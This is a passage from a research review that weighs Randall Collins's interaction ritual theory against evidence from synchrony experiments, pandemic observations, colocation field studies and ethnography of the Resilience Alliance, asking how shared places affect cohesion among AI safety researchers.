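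Timing explains much of this. Sociologists who transcribe recorded talk in fine detail have found that when a conversation goes well, the next speaker usually starts within a tenth of a second of the last one stopping. Silences of a second and a half are embarrassing. If a video link delays every signal by a fifth of a second, Ben hears Ana stop talking a fifth of a second after she does. He answers at once, but his answer takes another fifth of a second to reach her, so she hears a gap of 0.4 seconds that he never left. Collins counts half a second as several missed beats, so Ana may well find Ben a little hesitant, and he will think the same of her.

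Collins also conceded that if a device could synchronize people's nervous systems at a distance, it would have the same effects as bodily presence. Presence is therefore a means to focus and rhythm, and a researcher could in principle vary presence while holding focus and rhythm constant, or the reverse. The concession also makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever a remote group bonds, Collins can say that its medium must have carried enough rhythm.

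### The pandemic as a test

The lockdowns of 2020 separated people on a scale no experimenter could have arranged. Collins (2020), in *Social distancing as a critical test of the micro-sociology of solidarity*, treated them as a natural experiment, drawing on news reports, interviews and what he saw on his daily walks in California. He distrusted surveys because they miss behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

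Collins's first observation seemed to contradict the theory, which implies that masks should reduce solidarity between passers-by because they hide the face. In early April, almost everyone who stepped off the pavement to avoid him waved or called out a greeting, though he estimated that people normally greeted each other in fewer than a fifth of such encounters. He explained this with the German sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that a shared threat draws a group together. Greetings became rarer in May, and he saw three among the 267 walkers he counted in parks between 10 and 27 June.

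Collins says the timing confirmed his forecast. He had watched Americans put out flags after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most of the flags had stayed up for about three months. But his paper gives two versions of the forecast for 2020. Early on he expects the solidarity to last one or two months, and in the summary he expects it to peak at two or three. Because the forecast was so loose and he counted the greetings himself on his own walks, he was probably going to find what he expected.

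His evidence on remote meetings is more relevant to researchers. Collins sat on the board of a professional association that held a two-day conference call when a snowstorm prevented its usual meeting. During the call, somebody announced that the association had won a large grant, and nobody reacted. People time their applause by watching others, and no one wants to clap alone. When Collins next saw the board in person, he asked what they had thought of the call, and 18 of the 20 had disliked it. This is close to a comparison of the same event in two formats, because the same board was handling the same kind of business. But many people would dislike spending two days on the telephone, regardless of its effect on their solidarity.

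Video lets participants see each other's faces, but they cannot make eye contact because the camera is not where the other person's eyes appear on the screen. Constantly seeing their own face also keeps them self-conscious. Group size matters too. A court administrator whom Collins interviewed several times said that online sessions of about ten people were good for morale, but that she could hardly get a discussion going in larger ones.

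Collins concluded that remote work continues, but with less solidarity and energy. He also thought that people who had already met in person kept up their relationships online fairly easily, while people who had never met struggled to form significant new ones, though he gives no figures for this. If he is right, a cohort fellowship could gather its fellows for a few weeks and then let them disperse, but one that ran online from the start would produce few lasting ties.

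The pandemic is hard to use as a test because people lost much more than company. A survey in May 2020 found symptoms of depression in 24 per cent of Americans, double the share in 2014, but fear of illness or of losing a job could explain that as easily as a shortage of rituals. About half of pupils said they felt unmotivated to finish online assignments, though, as Collins points out, nobody knew how much attention pupils had paid in the classroom. He did make one prediction that could be proved wrong, which was that religious belief would fall drastically among people who went without services for one to two years.

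### Walking in step

Laboratory experiments remove most of these confusions because the experimenter assigns treatments at random. The ones closest to Collins's theory concern synchrony, in which two or more people move, or feel a touch, at the same time. In one of the most cited, Wiltermuth and Heath (2009) sent people on a seven-minute walk round a university campus with two other participants and an experimenter. Some groups walked in step and others walked normally. Afterwards, those who had walked in step were no happier than the others, but they felt more connected to their companions, trusted them more, and felt more similar to them and more like one team.

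*Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) pooled 60 experiments on synchrony, such as moving in time with others. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For attitudes such as liking and closeness, g was 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.57). For behaviour such as helping and cooperating, it was 0.45 (0.30 to 0.60). Across both kinds of outcome, the average person who had moved in time with others scored higher than about 68 per cent of the comparison group.

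Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) pooled 42 studies with 4,327 participants and found that synchrony had a medium-sized effect on helpful behaviour and a somewhat smaller one on how bonded people felt. Agreement with the other review adds less support than it might seem to, because both summarised the same field.

Rennung and Göritz found no sign that the effect of synchrony depended on music or on the number of partners. Behaviour changed more when people deliberately kept time together than when they happened to follow the same beat. Synchrony also produced more goodwill than every kind of comparison activity except doing something else together, such as solving a puzzle or talking. Only four experiments made that comparison directly, so the finding could easily change. If it holds, research groups, which spend most of their time talking and solving puzzles, may bond as well through their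 ordinary work as they would by moving in time.

In the typical experiment, both groups are in the same place. In Wiltermuth and Heath's, the people who walked out of step had the same companions on the same paths. The experiment tested rhythm while holding presence constant, so it cannot show that presence is necessary. *Children in sync* (2024) comes a little closer to separating the two. Pairs of children swung in or out of time, with either a transparent or an opaque barrier between them. Those who swung in time cooperated better afterwards, and the type of barrier made no significant difference. Apparently the children did not need to see each other's faces, although Collins thinks faces do much to spread a mood. But they were still side by side, so the study does not show what would happen over a video link.

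### How much of the effect people expect

An experimenter who hopes for a result and knows which group a participant is in can influence the result without meaning to. When Rennung and Göritz looked only at experiments whose experimenters did not know, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.30. The effect on behaviour became indistinguishable from zero, although that estimate came from only nine experiments. Many of the behavioural measures involve the experimenter directly. In one common task, the experimenter drops some pencils and notes whether the participant helps to pick them up, so a hopeful experimenter could unintentionally drop them in a way that encourages help.

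Participants also have expectations about synchrony. Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, gave 216 people a short description of the campus walk and asked them to predict how the walkers would feel. The readers expected walking in step to make people feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, but not happier. Wiltermuth and Heath had reported the same pattern among people who took the walk. Atwood and colleagues also cite Schachner and Garvin (2010), who twice repeated another of Wiltermuth and Heath's procedures with experimenters who did not know which condition participants were in, and found no increase in cooperation or trust.

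People can correctly predict the effects of an experience they have not had. Most would correctly predict that a hot bath relaxes, but that doesn't mean baths work only through expectation. Atwood and colleagues doubt that people know themselves well enough to predict the effects of synchrony this accurately, and add that even a correct expectation would inflate the measured effect. They accept that their survey does not disprove a link between synchrony and goodwill. They also found no detectable difference in size between the predicted effects and the felt ones, but only 30 people took part in the original walk, so they could have missed a fairly large difference.

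The experiments with uninformed experimenters are the stronger evidence, and they suggest that expectation accounts for a good part of the pooled effect. If the true effect on attitudes is about 0.30, the average person who moves in time scores higher than roughly 62 per cent of the comparison group on a questionnaire filled in shortly afterwards. Even that figure may be too high, because keeping experimenters uninformed does not control for what participants expect. In a plan for a global experiment on singing together, Savage and others say that bias and unsuitable controls leave it unclear whether singing bonds people more than speaking does.

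People can't be kept from knowing that they are at a retreat, and most who go expect to come back closer to the others. Surveys taken at the end will record some of that expectation as an effect of the retreat. The closeness may still be real, and an organiser might not care what caused it. But Collins says that focus and rhythm build the bond, and he would be wrong if people bonded mainly because they expected to.

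### Shared arousal at real gatherings

Rennung and Göritz found only one experiment conducted outside a laboratory, but other researchers have taken measurements at real gatherings. Konvalinka and colleagues (2011) studied a fire-walking ritual and found that the bodily arousal of spectators rose and fell with that of the people crossing the coals. People can therefore share a pattern of arousal without making the same movements. This fits Collins's account of a common focus and mood better than it fits the experiments on marching. Páez, Rimé and colleagues (2015) found that protesters' emotional reactions also became more alike.

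According to Rennung and Göritz, the fire-walking study also showed that people synchronise most with those they are related to. Someone watching her husband cross hot coals has a reason for a racing heart that a tourist lacks. In that case the bond came first and produced the synchrony, so if an observer films a seminar and finds everyone laughing in time, the participants may already have been friends. Filming a group from its first meeting, before its members know each other, would show whether synchrony or the bond came first.

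### Groups that meet through a screen

Studies of online groups have tested whether the effects Collins describes also occur when people are not together. DiMaggio, Bernier, Heckscher and Mimno (2019) examined online brainstorming events that a huge international company held for its employees in 2003 and 2004. According to Collins's summary, the events fitted some of the patterns of interaction rituals. They took place in discussion threads, a medium from which he had expected very little, so the finding counts against his more pessimistic remarks about email. But the employees already shared an employer and probably much of their vocabulary, and Collins had allowed that remote contact works better when people bring symbols with them.

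The dissertation *Social Cohesion in the Fat Liberation Community on Twitter* tested several of Collins's claims by measuring how exchanges between campaigners affected cohesion. It reports support for several of them and finds that high-status users did a lot to hold the group together, which resembles his account of the person at the centre of a gathering, whom everyone watches. *Between Online and Offline Solidarity*, on Italy's 2020 lockdown, suggests that social media may have produced a collective effervescence of their own while people were apart. Collins interpreted the same months as a period of weakened ritual. Since Italians faced a common danger, they might have felt united even without the internet.

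Sociologists may underrate online contact, as these studies argue. *Beyond Bodily Co-Presence*, which followed six players of the online game World of Warcraft for two months, reasonably points out that this branch of sociology grew out of the study of face-to-face encounters and so tends to treat anything else as a weak substitute. But studies of six players or of one Twitter community can at most show that online rituals happen. To rank those rituals against meetings in person, a study would have to compare the two.

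In March 2013, a football match in Tunisia was played without spectators because of political tension, and fans at home used an app that played recorded cheers through loudspeakers in the stadium. The cheering grew louder as more people tapped and as they tapped faster. Collins, relying on a newspaper account, reports great enthusiasm and credits the feedback, since each fan could hear the noise rise and fall with what the fans were doing. Online gatherings may need similar feedback. On most video calls everyone but the speaker is muted, so the speaker hears no laughter after a joke. Small groups that leave their microphones on might do better, which would fit what the court administrator said about sessions of ten.

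A research programme could test all this at modest cost by randomly assigning new members to three versions of the same weekly seminar: one in a room, one on video, and one on video after a first weekend together in person. If Collins is right about old and new ties, the third group should resemble the first much more than the second.

### From minutes with strangers to years with colleagues

The main strength of the synchrony experiments is random assignment, which rules out a selection effect, but they differ from working in a hub in almost every other way.

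It is uncertain how long the effects last. *Still Want to Help?* tested whether people who had coordinated their movements were still more helpful 24 hours later, and reports that the benefit lasted longer than earlier work had suggested. It attributes this to people seeing themselves as members of one group, rather than to their liking each other more. A day is within the range Collins guessed for emotional energy. If the half-life is twelve hours, a quarter of the lift remains after a day, and if it is three days, nearly four fifths does. Telling these apart would take measurements at several points, and helpfulness is not the same as confidence and initiative.

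A single session also can't show the effects of repetition. People might gain a little from every seminar, or they might get used to them and gain nothing after the first month. *The quest for meaning and self-reconstruction*, a study of older adults who do square dancing or Tai Chi daily or weekly, argues that frequent, low-intensity gatherings give people lasting energy. It presents this as an extension of Collins's work, which it describes as focused on occasional, intense events, although Collins applied his model to ordinary conversation from the start. If the finding holds for researchers, it would support the prediction that frequent contact sustains people better than rare events. But people who enjoy these activities are the most likely to keep going, and the study did not use random assignment to rule out that explanation.

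Most participants in the experiments were students, and few knew each other well. Rennung and Göritz found four experiments on attitudes, and one on behaviour, in which participants did know each other well. Seven minutes of walking in step would hardly change how colleagues see each other after several years of favours and quarrels. A small increase in trust could matter much more in the first week of a fellowship, when people have little other reason to trust each other.

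We also cannot convert a score on a trust questionnaire into the chance that someone will still be working on a camp's approach in three years, which depends on job offers, funding, children and the results of the research as well. The experiments do not show that the extra goodwill helps research, either. *How moving together binds us together* (2019), a review of this literature, concludes that moving together gives people a sense of belonging and makes them readier to adopt the group's ideology "without critical thinking". In an alignment camp, this could lead more people to stay and use the camp's vocabulary while making them worse at noticing wrong arguments.

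## Field and natural experiments on researchers who share a place

Economists and sociologists of science have studied working researchers rather than student volunteers, following some for years after a meeting or an office move. They count joint grant applications, joint papers, citations and emails. A few assigned researchers to rooms at random, and others used unplanned disruptions such as a hurricane or asbestos in laboratory buildings. None measured how confident people felt afterwards or how attached they became to a group, so the results bear on Collins's theory only indirectly.

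### Ninety minutes at Harvard Medical School

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 for projects that would use advanced medical imaging on clinical problems. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes an experiment built into the application process. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, which drew 402 people in all. At each event, after a half-hour introduction, participants split into four rooms of 28 to 43 people, assigned by lottery. Half the people in each room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped. The conversations lasted 90 minutes in total.

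The researchers compared pairs of people in the same room with pairs who came on the same evening but went to different rooms. Everybody heard the same introduction, could mingle over refreshments in the break, and later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so same-room pairs differed only in having the chance to talk at the posters. By the deadline in March, 19 of the 6,702 same-room pairs (0.28 per cent) had applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 different-room pairs (0.16 per cent), a rate about 75 per cent higher. At the different-room rate, about 11 same-room pairs would have applied together.

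The result therefore rests on eight extra pairs. Boudreau and his co-authors give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent, but their simplest comparison is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval that just includes zero. The sessions probably helped, though the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to a doubling. The estimated effect was about a third as large as the association with working in the same hospital, and about a hundredth of the association with having written a paper together. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs no better scores than other applications.

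By Collins's criteria these evenings were weak rituals. As at Collins's staid New Year party, the room never had a single focus, because the posters split it into a dozen or more conversations. Each conversation could have been a small ritual, but people whose posters stood side by side were not detectably more likely to team up than others in the room. Participants seem to have mainly learned who was working on what. Boudreau and colleagues also read the result this way. They think it takes a lot of effort to find a suitable collaborator, even among people at the same university, but they acknowledge that meeting face to face may also have built trust and personal chemistry.

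In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the same people for another six years. The participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people faced each other at close range, which gave usable data for 306 of them. On average, same-room pairs wrote no more papers together between 2013 and 2018 than different-room pairs. The estimated difference was -0.007 papers per pair (standard error 0.014), compared with an average of 0.031 papers per pair. The estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a gain of around two thirds of that average.

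The average also combines opposite effects. Pairs who talked and whose clinical fields partly overlapped wrote about 1.2 more papers together, although the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.6. Such pairs made up only 1.9 per cent of the 15,817 pairs in the data, or about 300, and only some 80 of those would have shared a room. Pairs who talked and came from the same field wrote about one paper fewer together and cited each other less. In the short run, however, same-field pairs had benefited most from the sessions, accounting for 11 of the 19 same-room applications but only 9 of the 33 others.

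Lane and colleagues attribute the later decline to competition, because scientists in one field want the same grants and credit. They add that the life sciences reward whoever publishes first, and that other fields may be more open. People at an alignment camp work on the same thing, so if the Harvard pattern carried over, bringing them together would lead to a burst of joint applications followed by some rivalry. That would be consistent with Collins, whose example of Marx and his former friends follows a similar pattern.

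### How many collaborations a hub of 100 would gain

A hub of 100 people contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. At the Harvard base rate of 0.16 per cent, about 8 of those pairs would apply for a grant together without any shared session. If every pair shared one session like those at Harvard, the rate would rise to 0.28 per cent and about 14 pairs would apply, 6 more than before. The confidence interval for the increase is 4 to 112 per cent, which corresponds to between less than 1 and about 9 extra pairs.

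The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Pairs expected anyway | Pairs expected with sessions | Extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair shares a session | 7.9 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| One evening in three rooms, so only 1,617 pairs share a session | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Every pair shares a session and works in the same area (0.35 per cent rising to 0.94 per cent) | 17.3 | 46.5 | 29.2 |
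| Every pair shares a session, and the outcome is a joint paper within a year (base rate 0.06 per cent) | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

The second row is the closest to what Harvard did, since a hundred people can't all talk to each other in one evening. A Harvard evening lasted a little over two hours, so 100 people would spend about 225 hours in total to gain two collaborating pairs, or more than 100 hours per pair. That may be worth it if one of the pairs goes on to do something important, but Boudreau and his co-authors say they cannot tell whether such events are worth the time.

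The third row most resembles an AI safety hub, where many people work on neighbouring problems. It is also the least reliable, because it depends on those 11 same-room pairs, and Lane's follow-up suggests that same-field partners may not stay together. The fourth row assumes that a session would raise joint papers by the same 75 per cent, which the follow-up did not find on average.

There are other reasons to expect fewer than six. The Harvard researchers could win $50,000, but only if they applied with at least one other person. Many of them came from different hospitals, whereas people at a hub have usually already met, so a session would introduce fewer of them. An organiser also can't multiply six by the number of weeks in a year, because people would learn much less from a second session with the same group. Collins would expect repeated meetings to keep having some effect, but the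 Harvard team never brought the same group back, so the experiment didn't test this.

### A conference that did not happen

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting, the largest in the field, because of Hurricane Isaac. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to estimate how a conference affects collaboration. The organisers gave less than 48 hours' notice, so the people due to attend had already decided to go and presumably had their papers ready.

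Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the researchers looked at more than 17,000 people who attended either this conference or a rival one in the American Midwest between 2009 and 2012. From the trends at both, they calculated that people due at the cancelled meeting would have written 624 joint papers if it had gone ahead. They wrote 548, which is 76 fewer, or about 12 per cent. The meeting usually draws about 3,000 people, so the loss was about one paper for every 40 people who would have attended.

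The estimate of 624 is right only if people at the two conferences would otherwise have collaborated at similar rates. Unlike the Harvard lottery, though, the storm took away an entire real conference, including its dinners and corridor conversations. The loss was greatest for scholars who worked far apart on closely related subjects, since colleagues in the same city had other chances to meet. An alignment researcher in a town with no hub is in the same position, and this evidence suggests she has the most to gain from an annual conference.

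Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, studied the Gordon Research Conferences, small residential meetings at which scientists discuss unpublished work. People who attended became more likely to write papers with other participants, especially if they were new to that conference's community. A week-long retreat with shared meals is much closer to Collins's idea of a strong ritual than a crowded convention. If shared excitement were driving the collaborations, regulars should benefit at least as much as newcomers, because they already belong to the group and have its symbols. Newcomers have more people left to meet, so their larger gain favours the simpler explanation that the conferences help researchers find collaborators. Regulars might still get something from the week that does not lead to a new co-author.

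Like conferences, cheaper travel increases scientific collaboration. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé studied what happened when a low-cost airline opened new routes. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018), good scientists in weak local environments benefited most. Lower travel costs also led to more novel and higher-quality projects, and to more work that combined skills from different sub-fields. The researchers began with chemistry and then checked the results in mathematics, where people seldom need to travel to use a machine. For AI safety, this suggests that a travel budget may provide some of the benefits of a shared office, at least for good researchers who are isolated.

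### Neighbours nobody chose

People normally choose where to work, so an office full of collaborators may only show that collaborators like to be near each other. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying the Jussieu university campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move and limited space gave some of them neighbours they had not chosen. Labs that became neighbours were then much more likely to do research together. *Proximity Matters* (Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024), a study of collaboration in AI, reports Catalini's estimate as 3.5 times the previous chance of a joint publication.

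Most of the increase came from labs that would otherwise have had trouble finding out about each other. Neighbouring labs also came to work on more similar topics and to cite more of the same literature. Labs that moved apart after being neighbours did not collaborate any less. This makes the Paris results hard to explain by emotional energy, which should fade within days if nothing renews it. The separated labs could still meet, though, and two groups halfway through a project have good reason to finish it. But the pattern is what one would expect if the hard part of working with somebody is discovering that they exist and are worth the effort.

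Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2022), in *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, studied start-ups in a large American technology hub, where the firms did not choose their own offices. They tracked which web technologies each firm adopted, as a sign of what it learned from others. Firms learned from close neighbours, but the effect disappeared over short distances, even within one floor. Neighbours were also more likely to go to the hub's social events together, and firms learned most from those they socialised with but did not closely resemble.

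Of the building studies, this one fits Collins's theory best, because proximity seems to have mattered through socialising. Merely sharing a building did little for two firms at opposite ends of it, as Collins would predict for people who are physically together without a common focus. But adopting a neighbour's software shows that information travelled, which can happen at social events that generate little emotional energy.

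In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) took papers published in 2015 in 15 fields, picked two works that each paper cited, and asked the author how much each work had affected the research. Ratings ran from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). Works by people at the author's own institution scored highest. Scores were lower for works from the author's own department and for works from another institution in the same city.

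In the study's model, coming from the same institution multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by 8.6 when the cited and citing texts had nothing in common, and by about 2.8 when they were as similar as possible. Most citations are to fairly similar work, so the 8.6 describes an unusual case. Citing authors also gave higher ratings when they knew the cited author, had heard the work in a talk, or had got it from a colleague, while finding it in a database added very little.

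Duede and colleagues conclude that chance encounters on campus have real power to produce new ideas. They were partly answering a *New York Times* article that had found no evidence for this. Their survey can't settle the matter because it covered only works that people had cited. A chemist routinely cites dozens of chemistry papers, but she will probably cite the linguist across the courtyard only if his work changed what she did. That alone would make colleagues in distant fields look unusually influential. Response rates also ranged from about 13 to 34 per cent depending on the field, and some people may have remembered a friend's paper more generously than a stranger's.

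*Community Structure and Patterns of Scientific Collaboration in Business and Management* (Evans, Lambiotte and Panzarasa, 2011) maps the joint papers of 2,609 British researchers who took part in a national assessment in 2001. The researchers mostly worked with people at their own institutions, and otherwise tended to choose people at institutions that were nearby or had a similar research rating. Evans and colleagues explain this by opportunities for contact, but they also point out that universities hire people whose interests fit those of existing staff. A hub that admits applicants by research area does the same, so the fact that its members write papers together doesn't show that sharing a building caused it.

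### Working at a distance

Remote teams offer a different kind of evidence, because a team that already exists does not have to search for its members. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed about 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the sources it built on. On this measure, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores close to the maximum, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson co-authored, scores slightly below zero.

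Lin and his co-authors studied 20 million papers and found that the share of disruptive papers fell from 28 to 22 per cent as the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres. After they adjusted for differences in team size, field, period and the people involved, the share fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent. That gap is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but a research group would hardly notice it. Papers by more distant teams also received more citations. They counted a team as onsite if everyone was in the same city, so two people at opposite ends of London would qualify without ever having shared an office.

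They also used the contribution statements that some journals print to compare what the same scientists did in local and remote teams. The scientists helped conceive the research in 63 per cent of cases when the team was local and 51 per cent when it was remote. They helped with the writing in 60 per cent of cases in local teams and 49 per cent in remote ones, but performed experiments about as often in both. Remote members seem to carry out plans more often than they help make them.

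The gap between local and remote teams was widest when one researcher was well known and the other was not. In local teams, the chance that two authors conceived the work together was about 34 per cent, whether or not one was far more cited than the other. In remote teams it fell from 33 per cent for equals to 23 per cent for the most unequal pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that working in the same place lets newcomers help form ideas. This fits Collins's view of what pupils get from eminent teachers. If he is right, a cohort fellowship should lose more by going online than a collaboration between two established researchers would. Lin and colleagues also mention a plainer explanation. Many unequal pairs in local teams are probably students and their supervisors, who discuss the students' projects as part of their job.

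Frey, who co-wrote that study, later reached a more favourable conclusion about distance. *Disrupting Science* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) found that distance was a disadvantage mainly in earlier decades and has been an advantage since about 2010, which they link to better tools for remote work. If so, a study that pools papers since 1960 mostly describes scientists who worked together by post, telephone and early email. AI safety as an organised field is younger than that, and its members have had video calls and shared documents from the start.

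Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, randomly assigned pairs to meet in person or over video, which avoided the problem of who chooses to work remotely. They did this in a laboratory and with engineers at offices in several countries. Pairs on video came up with fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. Brucks and Levav attribute the drop in ideas to people on a call keeping their eyes on the screen, and argue that a narrower field of vision goes with narrower thinking. Collins also considers video calls worse, but he values a tight mutual focus because it builds solidarity. If Brucks and Levav are right, concentrating hard on the same thing could make a group less inventive.

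*The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (Carmody and colleagues, 2022) examined email at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after it sent its researchers home during the pandemic. It found a large loss of weak ties, the occasional contacts between people in otherwise separate circles, and a partial recovery when people came back for some of the week. Duede and his co-authors cite a similar finding by Yang and others (2021) among tens of thousands of employees of a technology company, whose contacts became more static and more confined to their own groups. Camps could therefore survive the closure of an office quite well while losing touch with each other.

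Toobaee and colleagues come closest to the subject of this report, because they studied AI researchers. They collected 45,738 publications from 2001 to 2019 whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning, and asked which pairs of authors would publish together in the next two years. Other things equal, a 10 per cent increase in the distance between two authors lowered their chance of publishing together by 3 to 7 per cent. Among the Canadian authors in the sample, three quarters of collaborations were between people less than 7 kilometres apart.

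Distance mattered much less for researchers who already had co-authors in common. Shared co-authors raised the chance of collaboration at every distance, but most for people who lived far apart. In one model, similarity of research topics predicted collaboration better than either distance or shared co-authors. The effect of shared co-authors agrees with Collins's impression of old and new ties during the lockdowns. It would explain why someone who leaves Berkeley after two years can keep working with people there, while an equally able newcomer in the same distant town finds no one to work with. The data end before the pandemic and cover few of the informal posts in which AI safety researchers publish much of their work. Many neighbouring authors also share an employer, who may have told them to work together.

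### What cheaper searching would explain

Most of these studies measured who worked with whom, and some looked at what people worked on. Neither measures emotional energy or loyalty. Someone can find an excellent co-author at a conference and feel nothing for its organisers. A group could also become much more devoted to its ideas over a weekend without forming any new partnerships, and these methods would not detect the change.

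Nearly all the findings in this literature would be the same if meetings gave nobody emotional energy and being in the same place only made it easier to find out who was worth working with. The Harvard sessions would still have produced more joint applications, and cancelling the conference would still have led to fewer papers in its field, with the heaviest losses among distant scholars. Newcomers to the Gordon conferences would still have benefited more than regulars. Paris labs would still have begun working with their new neighbours and continued after they moved apart. Distance would still matter less to AI researchers with co-authors in common, since a mutual colleague can introduce them.

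The exceptions are the studies of people who already had a partner, such as Brucks and Levav's pairs and the scientists who contributed less to the thinking when their team was remote. Being together must have helped them in some way beyond introducing them. It could be the emotional energy Collins describes, but it could also be letting their eyes wander round the room, or the ease of drawing on a whiteboard and interrupting each other when an idea is still half formed. Measuring the participants' confidence before and after would help to separate these explanations, but a difference in the number of ideas doesn't.

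These results suggest that sharing a place may make a school of thought less cohesive, which the people who run hubs may not expect. Talking at Harvard led to more joint papers for people whose fields partly overlapped and fewer for those in the same field. The start-ups learned most from firms unlike themselves, and scientists reported more influence from elsewhere in their university than from their own department. If AI safety works the same way, a building shared by several alignment camps will increase collaboration between camps more than within them. The share of papers that each camp's members write with each other, one of the four measures of cohesion, would then fall, though this may be good for the field.

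Only one result comes near the question of whether people stay with an approach. After the Harvard evenings, Lane and colleagues found that 21 per cent of same-room pairs published in journals devoted to advanced imaging, against 6 per cent of different-room pairs. Everyone had come because of imaging, so sharing a room seems to have kept some of them working on it for years. This could be commitment that grew out of the meeting, as a ritual account would have it, but it could also have a practical cause. Imaging needs scanners and people who know how to run them, so a neurologist who met such a person that evening had a reason to continue whether or not she enjoyed the meeting.

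## Long observation of groups that depend on intense meetings

Some sociologists have spent years with a single group to try to learn what counts of joint papers can't show, such as who became friends, what members quarrelled about, and why people who had worked together for ten years stopped. The group most like an alignment camp is the Resilience Alliance, a network of ecologists and social scientists who held small, intense meetings on islands.

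### The Resilience Alliance

The Alliance began as the Resilience Network, led by the ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling. Members studied how lakes, forests and the people who depend on them respond to disturbance. They called a system resilient if it could absorb a shock and carry on in much the same way. Resilience is not always welcome, since a lake turned murky by fertiliser may stay murky after farmers stop using it. The theory departed from earlier scientific thinking and became very influential in sustainability science.

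John Parker and Edward Hackett, two sociologists of science, wrote about the Resilience Alliance in *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012). The title refers to short periods of intense collaboration in remote places, which members called "island time". According to *Island Time, the Resilience Alliance and Scientific Change* (2012), a summary of the article, the organisers invited only a few people and used the meetings to build solidarity and emotional energy as well as to discuss ideas.

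Islands provide two of Collins's four ingredients almost automatically. Everyone is bodily present, and the sea and the invitation list keep others out. A shared focus is also easier when nobody can go back to the office. The mood depended more on Holling. According to Parker's chapter *Case Study and Methods*, he had developed his own theory of group interaction in earlier collaborations, along with social and emotional practices for helping groups do creative work, and he went on using them in the Alliance. So the rituals had been designed and practised beforehand. Holling was also charismatic and one of the most influential ecologists of his century, and with only one group to study, nobody can separate the effect of the islands from his.

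Parker kept following the group, and *Island Time* (Parker, 2025) draws on fifteen years of ethnography, a method in which the researcher joins in a group's life and records it. He worked at several sites and used five datasets that each cover a period of time, so he relies less on members' memories. But his account of how Holling discovered resilience comes from Holling, and a founder's story about the founding is itself one of the group's symbols.

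Parker and Hackett share Collins's starting point, that face-to-face encounters and the feelings they produce explain larger changes in science, but they differ from him over method. In the book's introduction, Parker argues that network analysis, the usual way to study groups that promote a new theory, can't capture what goes on in a small group or how ideas emerge there. This criticism also applies to Collins's history of philosophy, which relies largely on networks. Collins still endorsed the book and compared it to *The Double Helix*, James Watson's memoir of the discovery of the structure of DNA.

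### Friendship and sceptical outsiders

Every scientist has to come up with ideas and deal with people who doubt them, and Parker and Hackett looked at both. The island meetings helped scientists come up with ideas. Parker's book gives a large role to fun and to flow, which is being so absorbed in an activity that one loses track of time. It also gives a role to faith, and describes such groups as partly faith-based collectives. Members presumably need some faith, because they have to decide whether to spend years on a new theory when there is little evidence for it.

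The Alliance also had to persuade other ecologists of its new ideas, who were less sympathetic and sometimes hostile, and who tested the claims against established theory. Friendships helped members cope with how this scepticism made them feel. But Parker and Hackett also found that the emotional processes behind the creative work made scepticism more likely and harder to manage.

Collins's model suggests two reasons for this. The barrier that strengthened the group's solidarity also kept out the people who would later judge its work, so they met the ideas fully formed and in an unfamiliar vocabulary. And once a concept stands for a group of friends, doubting it feels like disrespecting them. Both reasons would apply to an alignment camp that develops its ideas at private retreats and then publishes them in its own terms.

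Parker and Hackett stayed with one group long enough to see the same friendships help at one stage and cause trouble at a later one. A laboratory experiment could hardly have found this. The people who walked in step round a campus filled in a questionnaire soon afterwards, and any harm from their new closeness would have taken years to appear.

### Growth, and the decision to disband

As the Alliance's ideas spread, more people wanted to join, and members had to work out how to grow without losing the intimacy that had made the group successful. Part of the difficulty is that each person has less time to speak in a larger group. In an hour's discussion, fifteen people can each speak for four minutes, while fifty people get a little over one minute each. In a group of fifty, most members are an audience, and in Collins's theory an audience gains less emotional energy than the people it watches.

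Parker and Hackett warned in 2012 that greater size and diversity could erode the Alliance's emotional culture. By then the group had already survived what they call the Maltese crisis, which threatened to break it up. Parker's book recounts the last three island meetings, partly in a late chapter called *Collapse*. Members were trying to turn a close group of friends into a formal organisation while keeping their old customs and relationships. The group went through what Parker calls secularisation, a term usually used for the decline of religion, and members became polarised over what to do next. As the conditions for good decision-making disappeared, they chose to dissolve the Alliance and reorganise.

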